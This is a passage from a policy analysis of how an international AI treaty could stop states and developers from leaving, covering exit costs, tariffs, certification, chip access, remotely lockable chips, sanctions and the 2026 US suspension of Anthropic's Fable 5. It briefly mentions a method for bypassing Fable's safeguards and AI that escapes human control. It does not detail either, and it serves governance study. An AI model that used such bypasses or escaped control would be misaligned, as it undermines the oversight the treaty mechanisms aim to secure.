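A state that leaves because it dislikes the body's costs or interference might accept certification, since it has no plans to build dangerous AI, but this would still be expensive. Scher and colleagues price sixteen H100 chips at about $500,000, so the data centre's 100,000 chips would be worth about $3 billion. It would also lose the use of existing models on those chips, which it could have kept by staying.

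North Korea's behaviour suggests that a state leaving in order to build the prohibited AI would not cooperate. When it expelled the inspectors in December 2002, officials covered the cameras and turned them to face the wall, according to an IAEA account. The monitoring equipment was then taken down. North Korea was still a member of the treaty and had not yet renewed its notice of withdrawal.

North Korea did cooperate later, when it expected to receive the economic aid and security guarantees offered in talks. In July 2007, it let inspectors confirm that it had shut down five facilities, but it stopped all cooperation in April 2009. A government leaving the draft treaty might similarly accept inspections in exchange for money or a promise of security, but the treaty offers it neither.

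The treaty relies on threats instead. Its Article XII lets members take "Protective Actions", which can go as far as sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes, against anyone developing superintelligence, including states that have left. Whether this would persuade a leaver depends on how likely it thinks an attack is. Suppose it would gain 6 by keeping its chips and winning the race, lose 10 if the others destroyed its data centres, and get 0 by leaving without chips. If p is the probability that the others destroy them, it refuses certification when:

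6 × (1 − p) − 10 × p > 0

It therefore refuses if it puts p below 37.5%. A small country facing the United States and China together would probably put p higher. The United States would hardly expect China to bomb data centres in Texas, since that could start a nuclear war, and China could reason the same way about American strikes. A country that had left would also no longer be bound by the treaty's promise not to retaliate against Protective Actions.

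Scher and colleagues admit that sanctions did not stop North Korea. They mention stronger measures, such as chips that other members can switch off, but leave them out of the draft.

The certification requirement could still warn the other members. A state that refuses inspectors in the first month of its notice is breaking the treaty while still a member, and the others have eleven months to react. A state with innocent reasons for leaving can show this by cooperating. However, a determined state could do as North Korea did and shut out the inspectors before giving notice. If the United States or China were leaving, it would apparently also keep its veto over challenge inspections until the notice ended, because the withdrawal article does not take away its vote.

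### An agreement with an end date

A state has less reason to leave if it knows when the limits will loosen. Besides the right to withdraw, Finke therefore proposes a fixed term of five years and a procedure for deciding what should follow. Members would set up an organisation to propose conditions for raising the cap on training compute. If they had not agreed on the conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. If they had agreed, the cap would rise in steps as the conditions were met.

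Finke grades the possible conditions on four criteria: whether a condition tracks whether the danger has fallen (accuracy), whether everyone can tell when it has been met (verifiability), how much sovereignty it leaves to members, and how well it has worked in earlier treaties.

| Possible condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
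| A fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A joint global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in safety research and public preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

Finke considers accuracy the most important, which favours the last row, but that row's condition is also the hardest to write down. In one experiment Finke describes, testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system give harmful answers, and nobody succeeded on all ten test questions. When the developers opened the test to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A treaty that raised its cap after the first result would have done so too early.

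Because of this difficulty, Finke's agreement would leave the conditions for relaxing its limits until members know more. The limits themselves would apply at once, unlike in the ozone treaties, which left precise limits until later. The conditions would have to cover AI systems that escape human control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. Members would have to approve them, so the organisation could not impose its own view of the risk.

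The fixed term is better than individual withdrawal in one respect, because it frees all members on the same day and so prevents any of them from gaining a head start through surprise. But a member that wants the limits to end need only refuse every proposal and wait. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues has no end date, so the limits stay in place if a member refuses to agree.

Better methods would also weaken the cap even if members never voted to change it. At the threefold yearly improvement mentioned earlier, a run at the cap after five years could match what a run 243 times as large would have achieved at the start.

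The end date also lets everyone time their preparations for breakout. Developers that expected no renewal could spend the final year buying chips and hiring engineers so they could start a much larger training run the day after the cap lapsed. Finke suggests that the agreement might also have to restrict these preparations, which would make it harder to enforce.

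## Ways to make leaving more costly

A country that keeps its chips and engineers when it leaves an AI treaty may lose very little unless other countries penalize it. Trade treaties, aviation regulators and nuclear agreements offer several ways to do that. Most work best against countries that depend on others, which is a problem for an AI body because American companies design most AI chips and China is trying to build its own supply chain.

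### Tariffs and import bans

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, restricts its members' trade with non-members. Under the current text in the UN Environment Programme's *Article 4*, members had to stop importing the first group of these chemicals from non-members in 1990 and stop exporting to them in 1993. They also agreed to list products containing the chemicals and stop importing those from non-members. The bans on trade in the chemicals cut non-members off from customers and suppliers in member countries.

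A country outside the Protocol can escape the bans if it reports its data and the members decide that it fully complies with the limits, so the penalty depends on compliance rather than on whether a country has signed. The Protocol also treats a country that rejects a later limit on one chemical as a non-party for that chemical only. With a similar rule in an AI treaty, a country that refused a lower compute threshold would lose some trade but could remain a member.

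It was harder to restrict goods that were made with the chemicals but didn't contain them, such as circuit boards cleaned with an ozone-damaging solvent. In a 1993 decision listed by UNEP, the members concluded that banning imports of such goods was not feasible. Customs officers can't detect a solvent that has evaporated, and they would have even less chance of telling whether a car's designers had used a prohibited AI model.

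Every UN member state eventually joined the Protocol. The trade limits probably helped, but substitutes for the chemicals were fairly cheap and rich members paid much of poor members' costs. The United States, then the largest producer, also supported the treaty, so nobody had to use the bans against it.

The economist William Nordhaus proposed a broader penalty for climate treaties. Members of his "climate club" would agree on a minimum carbon price and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. He calls a coalition stable if no country or group of countries would do better by joining or leaving. *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus 2015) found that without penalties the only stable coalitions cut emissions very little, but that small tariffs could hold a large coalition together.

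Nordhaus divided the world into 15 regions and estimated what each would lose by staying out. With a 2% tariff, the United States would lose $10 billion a year if it were the only outsider. It would also emit about 800 million more tons of carbon dioxide a year, which would do $16 billion of damage to other countries, so the penalty would be roughly the same size as the harm.

The tariff works less well when membership is more demanding. Nordhaus's calculations, quoted in *A Climate Club Approach to International Agreements* (2015), suggest that a relatively low tariff brings high participation if the carbon price is at most $50 a ton. By analogy, a small tariff might keep countries in an AI body that required basic security standards, but not in one that capped training.

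Nordhaus preferred a tariff on all goods to one based on the carbon in each product, because much of a country's pollution comes from things it never exports. The United States exports less than 1% of its electricity, so a carbon duty would hardly affect its coal-fired power stations. A tariff on American AI services would have the same weakness, because it would not apply to a model that the army or a company kept for its own use.

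A modest tariff can also benefit the countries that impose it, because it raises revenue and pushes down the price of imports, whereas most other sanctions hurt both sides. This advantage disappears if the target retaliates, so Nordhaus wants governments to amend trade law to allow these tariffs and forbid retaliation, though a country that had just left an AI treaty might ignore that rule too.

The penalty also looks small beside what a government might expect to gain from AI. Ten billion dollars was about 0.06% of American output in 2011. If the loss grew roughly in proportion to the tariff, a 20% tariff would be needed to offset a gain of $100 billion a year.

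Few governments seem willing to use tariffs to keep the United States in a treaty. When the United States raised tariffs in 2025, the European Union accepted a rate of 15% on most of its goods and suspended the retaliation it had prepared. China did retaliate, and its limits on exports of rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics, helped bring about a truce. A tariff strong enough to keep the United States in an AI treaty would probably need China's support. Nobody has tested the idea on climate either. The G7 countries founded the Climate Club in 2022 but included no tariffs.

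### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. It would set minimum standards and check whether each country had adopted and could enforce them. For example, a country might have to license large data centres and any training run above 10^24 operations. Members would refuse AI products from uncertified countries and goods made with the help of such AI. They could also refuse to sell those countries advanced chips.

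National regulators would inspect their own companies, so an American developer would not have to show its models to foreign officials. This would make membership less of a burden for the leading states. Countries without a capable regulator could ask the organisation to inspect companies for them.

Aviation already works similarly. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well each country supervises its airlines and airports, and publishes the results. It can't ground aircraft itself, but the American aviation regulator can bar a country's airlines from the United States if it decides that the country falls short of the international standards. China and the European Union have related rules.

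A country that wants to fly to these markets therefore has a strong reason to comply. Trager and colleagues note that accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, even though passenger numbers rose many thousandfold. Better aircraft must explain much of that improvement.

Other countries can act against American aircraft too. After two crashes of the Boeing 737 Max, China grounded the plane on 11 March 2019, the European Union on 12 March and the United States on 13 March. These regulators could act easily because airlines could fly other planes for a while and passengers were frightened. A ban on American AI would be harder to impose if businesses had built their work around it.

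The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, can impose a financial cost on a country just by giving it a bad rating. It puts countries with weak controls on a "grey" or "black" list, and banks and investors then treat them with more caution. In 2021 Kida and Paetzold, two economists at the International Monetary Fund, estimated that grey-listing reduces the capital flowing into a country by an average of 7.6% of its GDP. They studied emerging and developing countries, so the figure is a poor guide to what a listing would cost the United States.

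Countries respond to this pressure. Trager and colleagues report that the share of countries complying with the Task Force's forty recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022. The Task Force put the United Arab Emirates on its grey list in March 2022 and removed it two years later, after the country tightened its controls. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that it is less clear whether money laundering has fallen, because nobody can measure it well.

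A 2022 study by Steven Hoffman and colleagues found that treaties with enforcement provisions linked to trade or finance were more likely to achieve their aims. But governments may accept strong enforcement mainly in treaties they already mean to obey, so the provisions may not be why those treaties succeeded.

The main difficulty with certification is getting members to impose the bans. Each would prefer to keep buying from an uncertified country while the others stopped. Trager and colleagues therefore suggest making enforcement a condition of certification, so a member that kept trading would lose its own certificate.

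Suppose the United States leaves, and banning American AI costs each remaining member 3 units. A member that refuses would lose 5 units of trade if every other member cut it off. If only a share s of that trade is with members that still enforce the rules, it loses 5s. It therefore imposes the ban only if:

5s ≥ 3, or s ≥ 60%

Once members accounting for more than 40% of the trade refuse, the others do better by refusing too. Trager and colleagues warn of such a cascade if a key state leaves, and think a few large markets could be enough to start one. The rule is therefore very strong while all the large economies take part, but it could collapse quickly if the United States left.

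The bans are probably legal. World trade rules let countries restrict imports to protect life and health or essential security interests, and Trager and colleagues argue that restrictions based on an agreed international standard would usually be allowed. A ban would still have to be necessary, which depends partly on whether a milder measure would work. Nordhaus's tariff is harder to defend because it would apply to goods unconnected with the harm, so he wants to change the law instead of relying on a broad reading of it.

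The certification proposal has one large gap because it excludes AI that governments build for military or intelligence purposes. The United States or China could stay certified no matter what AI a military laboratory trained.

### Chips and models for members only

Countries could also lose something valuable by leaving, even if no one penalised them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Members would sell large quantities of the best AI chips only to countries that an international agency had found to be following its safety rules. A country that lost the agency's approval could regain it by complying again.

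The agreement would begin with a registry that gave each chip an identity number and recorded every sale. Audits would follow, and then security features built into the chips. Members would withhold chips from countries that refused the agency's rules only after these steps. Belfield estimates that the restrictions would cover fewer than one in 400,000 computer chips.

Few suppliers would have to cooperate to cut off AI chips to a country that leaves. Each of the nuclear-related goods under export controls has between six and 59 manufacturers, according to Belfield, whereas many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. A country also can't rely on stockpiled chips for long, because new ones soon outperform them.

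A country that could no longer buy AI chips could fall behind quickly. Belfield estimates that training GPT-4, released in 2023, took 2 × 10^25 operations, and considers a run 10,000 times larger possible by 2030. That would be growth of about 3.7 times a year. At that rate, a country that started with just enough chips for a leading training run and could buy no more would have roughly 27% of the chips it needed after one year and 7% after two.

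Withholding new chips from a country that leaves is more effective under a licensing system that lets training grow than under the strict ban Scher and colleagues propose. If the treaty instead holds training to a fixed cap, a country that leaves to exceed it doesn't have to keep up with growing training runs elsewhere, and the chips it already has may be enough.

China has faced limits on chip imports for years, so it has less to lose than a country that buys freely. The agreement would mainly offer China better access, which is worth less whenever the United States sells it chips without requiring safety commitments in return. In December 2025, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its powerful H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking a share of the revenue. In 2024, Belfield expected China to need years or even decades to make comparable chips, but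 China's progress since makes the longer estimate look doubtful.

The United States depends on foreign suppliers too. It needs TSMC in Taiwan and, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) points out, the Dutch company ASML, which makes all the most advanced machines for printing processors. Two of the three main suppliers of the memory these processors use are South Korean. If these countries acted together, they could slow American AI considerably. But Taiwan and South Korea rely on American military protection, and TSMC now also makes advanced chips in Arizona.

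Members might also share computing power or models. MIRI suggests giving them access to the coalition's data centres for useful applications, with technical help for poorer countries. This could appeal to a country with no frontier developer of its own, but it would do little to keep the United States, which would supply most of the computing power and receive little in return.

Sharing can also cause quarrels. Nordhaus gives the example of three regions that gain 300 units by cooperating and split them equally. Two can then propose 110 each for themselves and 80 for the third, and outvote it. The third can make a better offer to one of the others, so any division can be overturned. An AI body that let a majority reallocate computing time would invite the same disputes, so its treaty would need to fix the shares or the rule for setting them.

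### Chips that others can switch off

The stronger measures that Scher and colleagues left out of their draft would make countries physically dependent on each other. American and Chinese officials could install switches that let either country permanently shut down the other's data centres. New chips could need regular approval from several governments to keep running. Or members could put important data centres in other countries, whose governments could seize or destroy them if the owner withdrew.

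A kill switch works only if it receives a signal, so a departing country might defeat it by disconnecting the data centre. Requiring regular approval for chips to keep running avoids this problem. In the version Belfield describes, a small processor on the chip checks for a valid digital certificate, and the chip slows down or stops without one. Disconnecting the chip wouldn't keep it running at full speed, because it couldn't get its next certificate. Governments could also divide the approval cryptographically, so that a training run would start only if all of them agreed.

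Parts of this technology exist. Many ordinary chips have secure areas that protect data from tampering, and Nvidia has offered a version on its AI chips since the H100. Nvidia also said in December 2025 that it had built optional software to help customers track where their chips are. One way of checking a chip's location is to send it a message and time the reply, since a signal can't travel faster than light. (Belfield writes that the reply from a chip moved from Europe to China would take a few microseconds longer, but over that distance the delay would be tens of milliseconds.)

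Joint control by rival governments is much further from use. No manufacturer appears to sell AI chips that need several governments' approval to run. Scher and colleagues say tamper-resistant locks and remote licensing still need research, although they think some methods would take only "a little technological investment". A lock also has to resist a government that owns the chip, has skilled engineers and can spend months taking it apart, which is much harder than stopping a smuggler.

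Even if the locks worked, existing chips would not have them. If the world's stock of chips doubled every year and every new chip had a lock, only an eighth of the stock would be unlocked after three years. But at the speeds assumed in the first section, a thousand unlocked chips could still pass 10^24 operations in 29 days. The locks could prevent the largest training runs within a few years, but they would not enforce a cap of 10^24 operations until the old chips had worn out or inspectors had found them.

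Governments may not want the locks either. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips contained a hidden way to control them remotely. Nvidia denied it, and argued in August that no chip should have a kill switch because hackers could use it. Fear of remote control is reasonable, because if China could shut down American data centres, the United States would worry that it might do so in a crisis unrelated to AI, and might be tempted to shut down China's first.

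Putting data centres abroad needs no new technology, and Iran's nuclear agreement with the United States and five other powers is a partial precedent. Under the agreement, Iran sent about 11 tonnes of enriched uranium to Russia in December 2015. The United States left the agreement in May 2018, and by July 2019 Iran's stock was again above the agreed limit. Moving the uranium abroad had delayed Iran, but Iran still had the centrifuges to enrich more.

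A country that left but could manufacture chips would be in the same position. The United States would also have to move an enormous amount of equipment, since it has most of the world's AI computing power. It is also hard to name a host country that both the United States and China would trust and that could refuse to hand the data centres back to either of them. This method would be easier to use on a middle power, which may already rent much of its computing power from data centres abroad.

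### Sanctions and force

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues allows sabotage, seizures and military strikes, but members would normally first try trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council.

The draft allows force only if there is credible evidence of a dangerous project and the response is necessary, proportionate and a last resort. The attacker must explain publicly what it is targeting and when it will stop, and it may not use the attack to seize territory or change a government. The Executive Council reviews the attack afterwards. Because the Council acts by consensus, the United States or China could presumably block a finding against itself.

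Sanctions raise few legal difficulties, because states are mostly free to stop trading with each other unless they have promised otherwise. But the UN Charter forbids force except with the Security Council's authorisation or in self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Scher and colleagues argue that the speed and scale of the threat may justify using force before an attack.

States that accept pre-emptive self-defence usually require an imminent danger that leaves no time for other means. A hundred-day training run would rarely meet that test before its final weeks, and even then it may be unclear whether the model is dangerous. A treaty also could not make aggression lawful, because under the Vienna Convention a treaty is void if it conflicts with one of international law's most basic rules, and most lawyers count the ban on aggression among them.

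The precedents don't suggest that force would work against a great power. Scher and colleagues cite the 1998 bombing of Iraq, the Stuxnet computer attack that destroyed Iranian centrifuges around 2010, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025, but neither country had nuclear weapons. MIRI presents the severe sanctions on North Korea as a good example of how the world can respond to such countries, but the sanctions did not make North Korea give up its weapons.

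Bombing a data centre might also fail to remove the danger, because a strike can destroy chips that take a year to replace but the owner may have copies of the trained model elsewhere. The risk of nuclear war makes an attack on American or Chinese data centres unlikely. The threat is much more believable against a middle power that has no nuclear weapons and no powerful ally.

### Would the penalties keep states from joining?

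Heavy penalties for leaving can deter states from joining, mainly when the penalties apply only to members that leave. The Montreal Protocol's import bans and Nordhaus's proposed tariff apply to all non-members, so a country can't avoid them by never joining.

In the earlier example, State A would not join once its exit cost rose from 2 to 4, because there was a one in four chance of a strict cap. Suppose the exit cost stays at 2 and the members instead impose a penalty of 2 on all outsiders. Joining would be worth 2.75 to A, while staying out would be worth 1, down from 3.

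| Policy | Value of joining | Value of staying out | Does A join? | Does A accept the cap? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exit cost of 2 | 3.25 | 3 | Yes | No, it leaves |
| Exit cost of 4 | 2.75 | 3 | No | It never joins |
| Exit cost of 2, and a penalty of 2 on all outsiders | 2.75 | 1 | Yes | Yes |

Penalties on all outsiders and benefits reserved for members both let the body demand more without driving countries away, because they make membership more attractive compared with staying out. Hardware locks and data centres abroad have the opposite effect if only members accept them, since a cautious government can avoid them by not joining.

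However, A had 3 before the body existed and can now expect only 2.75. It would join if the body went ahead, but would prefer that it didn't exist. A small country in this position can do little except complain. The United States could press its allies not to take part, or threaten tariffs on any country that did. Penalties on outsiders therefore have to start with a group large enough to withstand that pressure, and such a group is hard to assemble without at least one of the two leading AI states.

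### Who the penalties would bind

A second objection is that the penalties would bind weak states but not strong ones. Belfield accepts that critics could attack his agreement, like the Non-Proliferation Treaty, for dividing countries into those that may have a dangerous technology and those that may not. He thinks large chip importers such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia might resent it.

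A country that needs foreign loans has much more to fear from being put on the Financial Action Task Force's grey list than the United States, which issues the world's main reserve currency. In 2016 the Task Force gave the United States its lowest rating for the transparency of company ownership but did not grey-list it. This was not necessarily favouritism, because the Task Force lists countries on the basis of their ratings as a whole.

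Penalties that are weaker for powerful countries could still be useful. As training gets cheaper, more countries will be able to build dangerous models, and it is better to restrain some than none. But the unfairness weakens enforcement, because the body needs middle powers to impose bans and report smuggling. If the United States left without penalty, Brazil or India would have little reason to give up trade to punish a smaller country for doing the same.

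Founders could reduce the unfairness by copying the Montreal Protocol's exemption for outsiders that obey the rules, and by making penalties follow automatically from a published audit. Nordhaus would also excuse the poorest countries until their incomes rose. The United States would still be harder to punish than Kenya, but weaker members would have a better reason to cooperate.

### Leverage over the United States, China and a middle power

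The table ranks the devices by how much pressure they could realistically put on each kind of state to stay, with 1 as the strongest. The middle power is a country like the United Arab Emirates, with money and data centres but no chip industry. The ranks are rough judgements.

| Device | United States | China | Middle power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tariff on all goods | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Certification, with bans on uncertified AI products | 2 | 4 | 6 |
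| Access to new chips | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Hardware locks or data centres abroad | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Other sanctions and force | 5 | 6 | 3 |
| Shared computing power and models | 6 | 3 | 4 |

The tariff ranks first for the United States only because the alternatives are weak. It would need the European Union, China and other large economies to act together, and even then a government that expected a decisive lead in AI might pay it. Certification ranks second because American developers earn money in many countries and would lobby against losing those markets. They would probably lobby hardest if the ban began on a fixed date known in advance.

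China exports so many goods that a broad tariff would hurt it badly, particularly if the United States and Europe both imposed one. A ban on Chinese AI products would be harder to enforce, since several Chinese companies publish models that anyone can download and run. The most useful things an international body could offer China are better chips and access to foreign data centres.

Losing access to chips could leave a middle power unable to train a frontier model. The seller can also require hardware locks before delivery, and the buyer would have trouble removing them.

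The leverage from chips will probably shrink. As China improves its own chip factories, access to foreign chips becomes less valuable to it, and countries that buy Chinese chips will have less to fear from American export controls. If founders want to offer chip access to keep members in, they will get more in return for it now than in five years.

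## When the developer, not the state, can leave

A treaty binds states, but companies build most frontier models. If an international body refused to license a company's training run in Texas, the company could lawfully go ahead unless American law made the refusal binding.

States don't always pass the laws needed to make their international obligations enforceable at home. In 2004 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had to review the cases of 51 Mexicans sentenced to death, because the authorities had not told them they could contact their consulate. Within a year the United States left the protocol that had given the Court jurisdiction. In 2008 the US Supreme Court held, in *Medellín v. Texas*, that the ruling bound the country internationally but that American courts did not have to enforce it, because Congress had passed no law requiring them to. Texas executed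 José Medellín, one of the 51, that August.

Founders of an AI treaty could avoid this gap by requiring each member to pass the necessary laws before joining. The newest proposal, a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards that Singapore's foreign minister suggested in September 2026, leaves the matter open. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* notes that governments would still have to decide whether they or an international body would enforce the rules.

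An international decision could reach a developer in three ways, and the developer has a different way out of each.

| Route | Who can compel the developer | How the developer leaves | What leaving costs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| National licence | Its home government | Moves training and staff abroad | Chips, power, people and time |
| Rules on market access | Any government whose market it wants | Stops selling there | Its profit from that market |
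| Contract with an evaluator | Nobody | Declines the next test | Perhaps some trust or official goodwill |

### An order from the home government

In June 2026 the United States showed how quickly a government can act against a company on its own territory. On 12 June, only days after releasing its Fable 5 model, Anthropic received a government letter that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards removed. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

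Anthropic thought the order was a mistake. Officials were worried about a method for bypassing Fable's safeguards, but Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that the method had exposed only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. The company complied anyway. Deliberately breaking American export law can lead to 20 years in prison, so executives living in California had little choice.

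The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June, after the models had been offline for 18 days. In return, the company promised the Commerce Secretary that it would help officials draw up "protocols and standards" for its later models, according to Ghaffary and Eastland in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*.

No international body could have ordered this. The European Commission can take a model off the EU market but not the American market. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before launch, but Britain had no say in whether its citizens lost access.

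The legal basis for the order was weak. Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether answering a prompt exports anything, since the user never sees the model's source code or its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Commerce might reply that a rival can train a copy on enough of the model's answers. But the essay points out that engineers can also recover source code from compiled software, yet the rules on releasing technology to foreigners in the United States exclude compiled software. Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, but the government lifted the controls a week later, so the courts may never decide whether answering a prompt counts as an export.

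The government also gave little evidence, and the letter did not explain the security concern in any detail. S&P Global reported that when members of Congress asked the head of export controls whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that such assessments were the job of another part of the department. The United States would have a strong reason to leave an international body that treated an American company this way, but Anthropic had no comparable way to leave the United States.

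The directive is an imperfect precedent for a licensing treaty because it restricted who could use two finished models and did not stop any training. An executive order from the same month asks developers to give the government up to 30 days' early access to their most capable models. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes the order as saying that nothing in the relevant section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The United States would therefore probably need a new law to license training runs under a treaty. Anthropic says it would support a power to block unsafe releases if a statute set out a fair and transparent process.

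### When leaving a market is cheaper

A government with no frontier developer of its own can still set conditions for selling in its market. The EU's AI Act sets such conditions, and a company that dislikes them can stop selling there.

Suppose a company has a worldwide turnover of €50 billion and refuses to follow a costly EU rule. The Commission can fine it up to 3%, or €1.5 billion. If the company expects that fine every year, it does better by leaving whenever its yearly profit from EU sales is below €1.5 billion. The fine and the profit can both be written as shares of turnover, which gives a general test:

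leaving is cheaper than paying if: EU share of turnover × profit margin on EU sales < 3%

A company that earns a fifth of its turnover in the EU would leave if its margin there were below 15%. For example, with EU turnover of €10 billion and a margin of 10%, it would give up €1 billion a year in profit by leaving but still be €500 million a year better off.

The company can also obey the rule. The table shows what it would earn from the EU each year, in billions of euros, if obeying cost €1 billion or €2 billion, compared with nothing if it left.

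| EU profit before the rule | Stay and pay the fine | Obey at a cost of 1 | Obey at a cost of 2 | Best choice if obeying costs 1 | Best choice if obeying costs 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1.0 | −0.5 | −1.5 | Leave | Leave |
| 1.2 | −0.3 | 0.2 | −0.8 | Obey | Leave |
| 3.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | Obey | Pay the fine |

A fine alone can therefore make the company accept a burden no larger than its EU profit or the fine, whichever is smaller. This limit corresponds to a state's participation limit. The Commission can do more against a profitable company by ordering its model off the market. In the last row, the company would then obey, because obeying earns it €1 billion and leaving earns it nothing.

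These figures assume a fine every year. If the company expected only one fine and looked five years ahead, it would leave only if its EU profit was below €300 million a year. It would still owe any fine for what it did before it left.

A large technology group can leave more cheaply than the table suggests. The Act bases the fine on the whole group's turnover, but the group can withdraw one model and keep selling advertising or phones. In July 2024 Meta said it would keep a new model that handled images as well as text out of the EU because it found regulation there unpredictable.

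Developers have been slower to give up a whole market. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might leave the EU if it could not comply with the planned AI Act, but he took this back within days. Earlier that spring, Italy's privacy regulator had ordered OpenAI to stop using Italians' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy, then restored it about four weeks later after adding privacy notices and age checks. Those changes were a small burden compared with a rule that stopped a company from training its next model. A company that left the EU to avoid such a rule could continue training at home.

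### Tests that a company can decline

Developers have cooperated with voluntary testing more than might be expected. In May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the American institute, then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test their models before release. By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, and developers often gave it versions of their models with fewer safeguards so that it could look for dangerous abilities, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

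OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their 2024 agreements. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* said that every major American developer now took part. Its list of five doesn't include Meta, which Epoch AI counts among the five developers with the most compute.

Companies probably cooperate because testing is a small burden and finds flaws they would want to fix anyway. They have less reason to cooperate if a test might delay a valuable product. A developer could then offer the testers less time or a weaker version of the model, or refuse the next test, without breaking any law.

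The government can also let the testing decline. The Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported in November that the centre, whose name now refers to "Super Intelligence", had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. Its $10 million budget is about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials said the White House had recently become informally involved in supervising it. An international evaluation body that relied on this centre to test American models might receive very little.

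Developers can face pressure to accept voluntary arrangements. Mondaq's *New executive order sets voluntary framework for AI oversight and cybersecurity* suggests that they may feel obliged to offer the 30 days' early access, because refusing could damage their reputation and attract national-security scrutiny. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) reports that, while Anthropic's models were offline, OpenAI agreed to a government request to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to approved partners at first, but said such oversight "should not become the long-term default".

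The government had just shut one of OpenAI's rivals out of its own market, so OpenAI had good reason to agree. An international evaluator could not make a similar threat itself and would depend on member governments to do so.

Developers also can't easily judge what they are agreeing to. The White House finalised its testing framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported.

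### Promises without a notice period

A developer can also bind itself, but it can withdraw its promise faster than a state can leave a treaty. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy included a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The company removed that pledge in a new version that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported the change in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

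If Anthropic had paused alone while its rivals continued, it might have lost customers and influence without making anyone much safer. Governments make the same argument for leaving a treaty, and it is a reasonable one. A licence that applied to every leading developer would remove that excuse. But Anthropic's pledge to pause was weakest in a close race, when it mattered most, and nobody outside the company could enforce it.

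The White House Accord on Super Intelligence applies to several rival companies at once. President Trump signed it on 29 September with executives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a single page with four layers of control. Each company promises to monitor its models for dangerous behaviour, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor, and put a committee of independent directors in charge of the results.

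The accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or testing method, so the companies could meet its terms with audits of very different quality. A company that disliked its auditor could presumably hire another.

Officials met the companies on 3 December and set deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by the end of 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim to" have the board committees review compliance by that date. These deadlines make it easier to notice a company that does nothing, but there is no penalty for missing one. When Associated Press reported on the testing centre in November, the administration had not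 said how it would check compliance.

The accord could become more useful if governments turn its measures into law, which it acknowledges they may do, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*. Companies that already had auditors and board committees would then spend less to comply, and might resist the law less.

### What it would take to move

If a home government enforced a strict licence, a developer could try to train its models in a country outside the treaty. The imaginary training run from the first section gives an idea of the scale. Its 100,000 chips alone would cost about $3 billion. If each chip used 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, then:

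power needed = 100,000 × 1.4 kilowatts = 140 megawatts

That is roughly the average demand of 115,000 American homes. Many countries have that much electricity, though fewer could supply it to one site at short notice. Moving all of OpenAI's computing capacity would be much harder. At the end of 2025, that capacity was about 17 times as large and would have needed over two gigawatts.

The move would also take time. Even if the company built its new data centre in about four months, the record so far, it would need over seven months to produce a model it could have trained at home in three. Its rivals might overtake it in the meantime.

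The home government could make the move slower still. The United States already requires licences to export advanced chips to many countries. It has no standing rule that lists model weights as a controlled export, because the Trump administration cancelled the planned one in May 2025. But it could send another letter like the one in June, with a stronger legal case, because giving a foreigner access to the weights probably does release technology, according to Harvard Law Review. The letter would have to arrive quickly, because the company could copy the weights abroad within hours and no government could get them back.

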